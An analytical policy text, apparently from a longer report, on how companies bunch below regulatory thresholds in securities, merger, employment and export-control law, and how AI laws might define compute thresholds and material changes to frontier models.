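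US securities law sets several thresholds by public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. From November 2004, companies with a float of at least $75 million had to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected the floats that US companies reported from 1994 to 2018. They compared years when a threshold applied with years when it didn't, and found bunching below three thresholds. For each one they estimated the natural float of the marginal company, which was only just willing to shrink:

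| Threshold and years | What companies avoided by staying below | Natural float of the marginal company | Estimated cost of the duties per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million, 2003–2007 | The auditor's check and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, 2012–2018 | The loss of several exemptions for newly listed companies | $838 million | $713,000 |

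Crossing the $700 million threshold also had minor consequences before 2012. From 2007, companies above it had 15 fewer days to file their reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no bunching in those years. This supports the model's prediction about light duties, since companies bunched below the threshold only after crossing it had larger consequences.

Companies lowered their floats mainly by paying more to shareholders and borrowing to replace the money. They were also more likely to release bad news, which can lower the share price, in the quarter when they had to calculate their float. Ewens and colleagues found no change in investment, but *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared 806 companies below the $75 million threshold with 485 above it and found that the smaller ones cut investment.

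Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found a smaller effect at $75 million. Counting each company once a year from 2003 to 2015, Dharmapala expected 1,121 cases just below the threshold and found 151 more, an excess of about 13%. Almost all of the excess came before 2010. Dharmapala also estimated that the companies bunching below the threshold gave up at most about $1.2 million of float, compared with about $20 million for the marginal company in Ewens and colleagues' study. That study covered only companies that had been below the threshold a year earlier, and its data ended in 2007, which may explain part of the difference.

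Dharmapala warns that weak bunching below a threshold does not prove that a duty costs little to comply with, because companies may find it hard to control their float. An AI developer has much more control over its training compute than a company has over its share price, so the same compliance cost could produce sharper bunching among AI developers.

Merger law provides evidence that raising a threshold can also increase the activity it exempts. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify US antitrust authorities before large mergers. In 2001 its main threshold rose from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that had always required notice, and mergers between competitors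 with other mergers. Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply, with no such rise among the larger deals. Over ten years the change allowed mergers that consolidated more than $50 billion of US output.

These companies did not have to shrink their deals, because the threshold rose above them. Wollmann concludes that competitors attempted mergers they would not have risked if the authorities had been watching. A disclosure threshold can therefore affect behaviour well below it, which matters for bills that let regulators raise a threshold but not lower it. Companies also became more secretive. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that, by 2011, mergers with undisclosed prices had risen nearly 50% relative to those with published prices.

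Other companies did adjust their deals. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a study by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart of US mergers from 2001 to 2019, found about 40% more deals than expected valued just below the notification threshold. Buyers paid lower premiums for these companies but were more likely to pay in cash, keep the chief executive on, or promise later payments that depended on results. The researchers' 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which has the same title, adds that rivals' product prices rose after such deals in the retail industry.

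One merger rule resembles a change threshold for AI because it compares the size of a change with the size of the company. US public companies must tell investors about an acquisition that costs more than 10% of their assets. Barrios and Wollmann (2024) examined deals on both sides of that threshold in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*. The share of mergers that are between competitors falls sharply at 10%, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Antitrust officials search these public documents, so a company disclosing a deal to investors must also consider what other readers may do with the information. Likewise, an AI developer might worry less about the work of writing a short notice about a weakened safeguard than about the lawsuit or bad publicity that could follow.

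French employment law attaches much heavier duties to a threshold of 50 employees. A firm that reaches it must set up a staff council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and report its employment contracts every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many more had 49 employees than 50. It estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the resulting loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

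Most of that cost rises with each worker, so it also makes firms well above 50 employees smaller. F in the model has no such effect, since a developer far above the threshold pays it and still trains at its preferred size. In the French case, the drop at 50 is sharp in tax records but less clear in a second dataset built from records of individual workers. Some firms may have changed the headcount they reported instead of the number of people they employed, although the two datasets also count workers differently.

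### Nvidia's A800

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main limit applied to chips that met two conditions. They could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and their speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its data link ran at 600 gigabytes a second, and its score on the other measure was:

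312 × 16 = 4,992

By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a link of 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so the slower link was enough to exempt the A800. The slower link mattered mainly when customers connected many chips to train a large model. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link condition, which brought the A800 under the controls a year after the original rule.

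Nvidia could avoid the rule by failing whichever condition was easier to fail. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also combine a compute threshold with financial ones, so a company far above one threshold could still avoid the heavier duties by staying just below another.

Buyers can also respond to a limit on each chip by using more chips. Ansari points out that export controls depend on the government being able to stop restricted buyers from combining many weaker chips or renting equivalent computing power in the cloud, but the controls provide no way to do so.

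### Telling avoidance from efficiency

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has cut a training run to stay below a compute threshold. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but it attributes this to better algorithms. It has also asked for a threshold ten times lower, which a company trying to avoid the law would have little reason to do.

The A800 was easy to recognise as a response to the rule because people could compare it with the existing A100, which differed mainly in a number that the rule used. If a developer releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, outsiders can't make a similar comparison, because they cannot see the larger model it might have trained instead.

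The merger research suggests a way to test whether developers are deliberately staying below a threshold. Kepler and colleagues found that the cluster of deals moved each year when the threshold moved. They found no cluster in the hotel and property industries, which are always exempt, and none just below the following year's threshold. Ordinary business reasons do not easily explain that pattern. Similarly, if California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and models began to cluster just below the new figure, better algorithms would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also check whether models from developers the law does not cover cluster there too.

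There are too few large models for a bunching study to work well yet. If researchers expected ten models in a band just below 10^26, the number would vary by about three through chance alone. An excess of 13%, as Dharmapala found, would add about one model, and even an excess of 40% would add only four. Researchers would also need to know how much compute each model took, on both sides of the threshold. Most developers keep that secret, and the European Commission routinely receives figures only for models above its threshold.

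Measurement errors would blur the pattern further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. If one reasonable method gives 1.03 × 10^26 and another gives 9.8 × 10^25, a developer can choose the lower figure without changing its model. Such choices would add to any cluster below the threshold.

An investigator with access to company records could learn more from a single case by checking the planned size of the run, when the developer reduced it, and the reason staff gave at the time. If a developer planned 1.15 × 10^26 operations and cut the run to 9.9 × 10^25 after its lawyers explained the law, it would be hard to argue that the cut was only for efficiency. Efficiency would be a much more plausible explanation if the developer's methods had improved and it had planned 6 × 10^25 operations from the beginning.

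In the simple model, better algorithms don't reduce the preferred amount of compute at all. If a method makes every operation g times as effective, the benefit becomes:

b × log10(g × C) = b × log10(g) + b × log10(C)

The extra term is the same for every size of run, so the developer trains a better model with the same compute. Real developers may still choose smaller runs to free chips for experiments or for serving customers. But efficiency alone does not explain why a developer would stop just below a legal threshold.

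### Adding up related changes

A threshold for changes is easier to avoid than a threshold for whole models, because a developer can split one change into several smaller ones and still make the whole change. If a developer trains a model in five more rounds, each adding 25% to the total compute so far, the total triples, yet no round adds more than one third of the compute behind the previous version. An aggregation rule would add the rounds together.

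US air-pollution regulators have long faced the same problem. Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large plant needs a permit before making a change that would significantly increase its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, a significant increase is 40 tons a year. If a refinery divides an expansion into three projects that each add 30 tons a year, none reaches the threshold, but together they add 90 tons.

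The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts projects as one if they are substantially related, technically or economically. Under a policy it issued in 2009 and kept after a review in 2018, projects do not count as related merely because they happen close together. The EPA also presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate, though evidence can overturn this presumption.

Such a rule creates uncertainty, since companies and officials can disagree about which projects are related. An AI regulator could avoid much of this disagreement by adding up all the training of one model, whatever its purpose. But many harmless updates would then count towards the total, and a trivial one might push it over the threshold and require the developer to give notice. A three-year limit would also suit AI badly, because developers replace their models much faster than refineries replace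 their equipment.

A look-back window counts changes made within a fixed period, whether or not they are related. The EPA also uses one. Once a project is large enough on its own, the owner generally adds other emissions increases at the plant from about the past five years and subtracts decreases to find the net change. The FDA, by contrast, does not let an increase in one tablet filler cancel a decrease in another.

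Suppose an AI law required notice when training added more than 30% of a model's original compute within 12 months. A developer that added 7% every quarter would never have to give notice, because it would add only 28% in a year. After three years, it would have added 84%. A longer window would catch slower changes, but the developer would have to keep records longer, and old changes would continue to affect what it must report.

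Measuring over a period also helps with tests of company size, because a company can manage a single day's figure more easily than an average. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for its strictest reporting category from $700 million of public float to $2 billion. A company would enter the category only after exceeding the new figure for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin Procter's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC would also use an average share price, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. The disadvantage of a two-year condition is delay, because an AI start-up could train several generations of models before meeting it.

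Regulators can also make it harder to leave a category than to enter it. JD Supra's *Revised Definition for Initial Qualification* describes an SEC rule under which a company whose float reached $250 million had to bring it below $200 million to regain lighter duties. This discourages companies from reducing their float slightly just to escape the rule, but two companies with floats of $225 million can have different duties if only one of them previously reached $250 million.

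### Counting affiliates and judging purpose

A company might also divide an activity between several legal entities. In the 1980s some US investors wanted to buy more than $15 million of a company's shares without giving notice under the HSR Act. Each investor arranged for an investment bank to buy some of the shares and hold them until a later transfer. Neither the investor nor the bank exceeded the threshold alone, and the rules did not combine their purchases because they were separate companies.

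Laws can reduce this problem by counting affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act does for revenue and spending. But companies can arrange their ownership to fall outside the law's definition of an affiliate. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy shares in Koppers, an American company. No partner held 50%, so under the HSR rules nobody controlled the partnership. A lower ownership limit would cover more of these arrangements but also more ordinary investments. If the limit were 25%, a cloud company that owned 30% of two rival AI developers might have to add their figures together, even though it ran neither.

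US merger law also has a general anti-avoidance clause, Rule 801.90. If companies set up an arrangement to avoid their duties under the HSR Act, the authorities disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. They used the clause against the share-buying investors and Beazer. One of the investors, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000 in 1988, and Beazer agreed to pay $760,000 in 1992, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

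Federal Trade Commission staff ask whether companies chose an arrangement for a benefit that comes from avoiding or delaying the notice. If they chose it for an unrelated tax saving and avoided the notice only incidentally, they have not broken the rule. HSF Kramer, however, thinks companies may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold even if they do so only to avoid filing, because the deal really is smaller.

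By the same reasoning, a developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would not break an anti-avoidance clause, whatever its motive. The clause could apply if the developer stopped there and transferred the model to a partner for more training, having already agreed to take it back. Such a clause is therefore better suited to artificial splitting than to bunching.

Such clauses are also slow to enforce. In March 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for its medical equipment business before notifying the US authorities. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, so a company created for the deal held the voting shares until Canon had clearance. The authorities sued in June 2019, and Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each, in total less than 0.1% of the price. After a similar three-year delay, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in question.

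A current dispute shows how uncertain the boundary can be. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired many of its key staff. The HSR Act does not require notice of such licences or of hiring. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the deal might be a device for avoidance. HSF Kramer argues that it was not, partly because Groq still operates and can license the technology to others. A general clause makes honest companies pay for legal advice on questions like this, but it also makes aggressive arrangements riskier.

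### Smaller steps and earlier notice

Legislators can also reduce the reward for staying below a threshold by phasing in the duties. If all the duties begin at 10^26 operations and cost $100 million, the developer in the model will shrink a planned run of up to 2.15 × 10^26 operations to stay below the threshold. If the law instead adds duties costing $20 million at each doubling of compute from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27, the developer shrinks a run only when its preferred size is no more than 38% above one of the five thresholds. The largest cut falls from 53% of the run's compute to 27%.

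Having five thresholds makes the rules more complex, since developers must track all five and could bunch just below any of them. Some duties are also hard to divide. A company can send a one-page notice at a low threshold and begin annual audits at a higher one, but a partial audit may be useless. In addition, a model between the first threshold and the last would have only some of the safeguards that the legislature considered necessary for the largest models.

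A law could also require developers to file a simple notice for models somewhat below the main threshold, for example from 7.5 × 10^25 operations when the full duties begin at 10^26. If the true figure could be 30% higher than the developer's estimate, a model estimated at more than about 7.7 × 10^25 might actually be above the main threshold. The notice would cover all such models and give officials the figures they need to see whether models cluster just below 10^26.

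The EPA already uses a similar margin when it recommends how often to inspect plants. A plant can avoid the rules for major polluters by accepting an enforceable limit that keeps its emissions below the major-source threshold. If that limit is at least 80% of the threshold, the EPA recommends more regular inspections than for smaller plants. The owner can still keep emissions just under the threshold, but must prove that they stay there.

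Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The warnings would alert officials even if the developer said nothing. Providers would have to share their totals because each sees only the use of its own chips.

More developers would have to report under such a rule, and some might cut back to stay below the margin. If the notice cost $500,000, only developers planning to use between 7.5 × 10^25 and about 7.9 × 10^25 operations would cut back in the model. Research on mergers between dialysis companies suggests that notices can be worth far more than they cost. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* estimates that requiring notice of every such merger in the US from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion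 in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Those benefits depended on officials being able to block a harmful merger once they knew about it. California's regulators do not have that power over AI models.

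## Fixed numbers, general standards and combinations of the two

A legislature can decide in advance which changes a developer must disclose, for example by requiring a notice whenever extra training adds more than 25% to a model's training compute. It can also require disclosure of any "material" change and leave a regulator or court to decide later which changes were material. Legal scholars call the 25% threshold a rule and the "material" requirement a standard.

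### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of how to write laws, explains that rules usually cost more to create because officials have to work out the right answer before anyone acts. Standards usually cost more to use because each company has to work out what the standard requires of it, and a court may have to do the same work again afterwards. The more often people have to apply a law, the better value a rule therefore becomes compared with a standard.

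Suppose it costs $5 million to research and write a rule about changes to AI models, including experiments on which changes matter, and $500,000 to write a standard. Each decision about a particular change then costs $5,000 under the rule and $50,000 under the standard, which takes more work from lawyers, testers and officials. The rule becomes cheaper overall after:

(5,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (50,000 − 5,000) = 100 decisions

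Few companies would make these decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. If ten developers each revise their safety framework four times a year, the rule takes two and a half years to recover its cost, and it may be out of date by then. If they each update a model every week, the rule recovers its cost in ten weeks. On cost alone, a fixed number suits routine retraining better than changes to frameworks.

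Kaplow separates when officials decide from how detailed the law is. A table with a different limit for each kind of training would be more detailed than a single limit of 25%, but both are rules because a developer can look up the answer before it acts. If the Under Secretary of Commerce wrote specific enough criteria for "material" under the FRONTIER Act, that standard would become a rule.

A rule that is easy to apply can still cover the wrong changes. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that AI regulation should mostly start with general principles and become more specific as knowledge improves. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are better placed than regulators to improve those practices. Specific rules can also lead companies to comply superficially or exploit loopholes. They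 give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

Their recommendation depends on regulators and outside experts closely watching how developers interpret the principles, because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. California has adopted the general language without that oversight, since it requires no audit and lets each large developer decide when a model is "substantially modified". Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if each company alone decides whether it applies.

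### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with its risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore argue that heavier duties should depend on more accurate measures. Compute is easy to calculate and available before training, so it should trigger notices and risk assessments. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more accurate but harder to carry out, and they should determine which safeguards a developer needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

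This approach worked best when developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track the chips and energy companies bought and predict roughly how capable the next model would be. Reasoning models weakened that connection. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini, which probably took less than 10^26 operations to train, matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after its release, for example, legislators have to decide whether every use of it counts as training.

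Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter can be imprecise if it leads only to a closer look. This is a good reply to complaints about large, harmless models, whose developers lose some time on paperwork. It is less convincing for small, dangerous models, because a regulator may never look at a model below the threshold. A first filter for changes should therefore use a low percentage and require very little of developers that exceed it.

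### Several measures together

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use training compute alone. They divide thresholds into four kinds, each of which could also measure a change:

| What the threshold measures | Coverage threshold | Possible change threshold | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Safety staff fall by a quarter | At any time |
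| Cost | Training compute | Compute rises by a quarter | Before training |
| The model | Score on a hacking test | Score rises by 10 points | After training |
| Impact | Number of users | Number of users doubles | After release |

They recommend choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. Tests of dangerous abilities fit best if legislators want to prevent misuse, while the number of users fits best if the concern is disruption when a popular model fails. They also want regulators to be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its value.

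Each extra measure brings its own disputes. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which risk tests are trustworthy, and that the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it. They hope that government testing institutes and the companies' own safety frameworks will lead to agreed tests. Until then, a law with several measures may be fairer in principle than a compute threshold but harder to enforce.

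Which models a combined standard covers also depends on whether a developer must exceed one of the thresholds or all of them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The final version dropped the performance test and required a model both to exceed 10^26 operations and to cost more than $100 million to train. The May version would have continued to cover models that matched that performance with less computation as algorithms became more efficient. The final version would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

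A rule that requires disclosure when a change meets either the numeric threshold or the general standard is safer than one that requires both. A regulator that receives too many notices can see the problem and raise the threshold, but it may never learn about changes that developers did not have to disclose.

### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, many of which US law regulates according to their size and other characteristics, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. US law regulates drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

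This approach is particularly useful for changes because nobody has to decide what counts as a new or substantially modified model. A covered developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and on how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether the company described that decision as a new model, an update or a new training method. The duty could also cover changes that don't involve a model, such as abolishing an internal safety committee or guarding a valuable algorithm less carefully.

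Brundage and colleagues similarly think audits should examine a company's computing hardware and management as well as its AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many contributors, so this is not independent support.

Bommasani and colleagues object that thresholds based on the developer can miss small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and include large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending largely excludes those large companies but can still miss small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier and say they have no very good answer to this. They reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own and need separate regulation.

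They are more confident that the threshold would still work if companies tried to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below it. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

A spending threshold determines which developers must report, but not which changes. Calling a decision "major" takes as much judgement as calling a change "material".

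### Triggers based on tested capability

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger itself. It can include a small, efficient model that is good at hacking and leave out a large one that isn't. The US government took this approach in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

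A developer can ask the government whether a model in development has reached that level. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability thresholds can discourage research into risks. If finding a dangerous ability creates new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Government testing reduces this problem, but under a voluntary system the developer can still avoid the tests by not asking for them. A compute threshold could close that gap by requiring tests for every model above it.

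Another objection is secrecy. The government had finalised its framework by the beginning of August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted its Astra model, though neither companies nor the government have to disclose who took part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a review without published thresholds leaves too much to officials' discretion. US export rules have long included published limits on things like the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public measure of compute or capability so that developers know when to expect a review, and classified tests for the review itself.

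Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece, defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows enough to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. This justifies keeping the tests secret, especially as developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the threshold. If the threshold is secret, a developer that retrains a model every month would have to ask the government each time whether the new version had crossed it.

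Capability tests also make it hard for developers to tell early whether the law covers them, and how early they can tell is one of California's criteria for definitions.

### How the EU combines a number with a standard

The EU's AI Act sets a general standard, "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP meets it. Bullock and colleagues describe exceeding that figure as sufficient but not necessary for a model to count as posing systemic risk. The interim definition in President Biden's executive order made exceeding its own figure both sufficient and necessary.

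Suppose model A takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train but performs no better than many older models, while model B takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and is among the best in the world at finding software flaws. A rule based only on a training compute threshold between those two figures would cover A but not B.

Under the Act, A's provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate B even though it is below the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for the decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. Having at least 10,000 registered business users is one sign that a model has a high impact on the EU market.

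The correction for A is more reliable than the one for B, because A's provider has the evidence and a strong reason to present it. B's provider has no reason to draw attention to its model, so the Commission depends on published results, its own enquiries and the panel's alerts.

Changes inside a company are even harder to see from outside. The Commission can try a model that is on the market, but it can't see that a developer has shortened its testing. A similar combination for changes would therefore have to require developers to report material changes that fall below the numeric threshold. The SEC staff's 5% rule of thumb for errors in company accounts works this way, because a company must still consider whether a smaller error is material.

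### An illustrative rule for changes

The rule below is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and no measurements support its percentages. It would apply to developers already covered by a law on advanced AI.

| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Numeric presumption | The developer treats a change as material if it adds more than 25% to a model's training compute or cuts testing time before release by more than 25% |
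| Aggregation window | The developer adds up all changes of the same kind since its last notice about them, however long ago that was |
| Changes always reported | The developer reports any release of model weights, any new way for customers to fine-tune a model, and any safety commitment that it deletes or weakens |
| General duty | The developer reports any other change that a reasonable expert would expect to affect the risk of a catastrophe significantly |

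The developer sends the regulator a one-page notice within five business days of deciding on a change, and always before releasing a model that the change affects. It must then publish a full report, unless it exceeded only a percentage threshold and can show that the risk has not increased. To show this, it compares the model with the one in its last full report, so that small increases in risk can't add up unnoticed over a series of accepted rebuttals.

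The aggregation window has no fixed length, so changes are still counted together even if a developer waits between them. The count for each kind of change returns to zero after a notice.

### Five changes under three rules

The table compares this combined rule with two simpler ones. The "number alone" rule requires a full report when a single round of training adds more than 25% to the previous version's compute. The "material alone" rule requires a full report on any material change to a model, safety practice or framework, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material.

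| Change | Number alone | "Material" alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% more compute, used to improve translation | Needless report | Probably no report | Notice, with a rebuttal |
| Six increases of 10% each | Missed | Probably missed, or disputed | Notices after the third and sixth |
| Release of the weights | Missed | Probably reported, but open to dispute | Notice and full report |
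| Testing time halved | Missed | Disputed | Notice, with a possible rebuttal |
| One safety commitment deleted | Missed | Disputed | Notice and full report |

The model in the worked example took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 40% increase adds about 1.9 × 10^25. If the developer uses the added compute for translation and the model's score on a hacking test stays at 20%, the public would learn little from a full report. The combined rule still requires the developer to submit a notice and a set of test results. If the score rises to 35% instead, the rebuttal fails and the developer must publish a report. If the rule used only the word "material", with no number, the developer would decide for itself whether a 15-point rise mattered.

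Six increases of 10% raise the total by 77%, although no single round exceeds the 25% limit. The word "material" could cover the whole series, but a developer that assesses each round when it happens may never consider them together. Under the combined rule, the increase since the last notice reaches 33% after the third round and again after the sixth.

Most experts would say that releasing a model's weights is material, but a developer could argue that the model itself had not changed. The combined rule avoids that argument by explicitly listing weight releases. It may also produce a needless report, for example if the developer releases an old model that is weaker than many models people can already download. Such reports are acceptable because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them. For the same reason, a regulator might want more warning than the rule gives,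 since a notice sent an hour before the release would comply with it.

If the company halves its testing from 30 business days to 15, it may have a good explanation, such as twice as many testers. If the rule covered only "material" changes, with no number, the company could accept its own explanation and tell nobody. The combined rule requires it to give that explanation to the regulator, who can ask for the testing records. They might still disagree about whether the shorter tests were as good, but they would do so before the release.

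A developer could delete a promise to pause training if safeguards fail. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. The developer could argue that the deletion was immaterial because it had replaced the promise with something better, or because the promise was in a voluntary document. The combined rule covers every published safety commitment, whichever document it is in. It would also require a report when a developer removed a goal it had already achieved, though one sentence could explain the removal. People could still dispute what counts as a commitment.

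This comparison makes the combined rule look better than it is, because the rule's list already includes two of the five changes. If a developer abolished its internal safety committee without having promised to keep it, only the general duty would apply, and the result would be the same as under "material" alone. The combined rule also requires the regulator to do more work, reading every notice and judging every rebuttal. A regulator without technical staff might accept every rebuttal.

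The general duty could gradually make the list more complete. If several developers reported the same kind of change and the regulator found that it mattered, the regulator could add it to the list, so later developers would not have to judge whether to report it. This would follow Schuett and colleagues' advice to make requirements more specific with experience. The process would work only if some developers reported such changes before the list required them to.

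The legislature could put the general duty and the first list in the statute and let the regulator set the percentages. Bullock and colleagues note that agencies can update a definition more easily than legislatures can, but that companies have more grounds to challenge a regulation in court than a statute. US federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A federal law would therefore be safer if it expressly allowed the regulator to set, raise and lower the percentages, and to add changes to the list.
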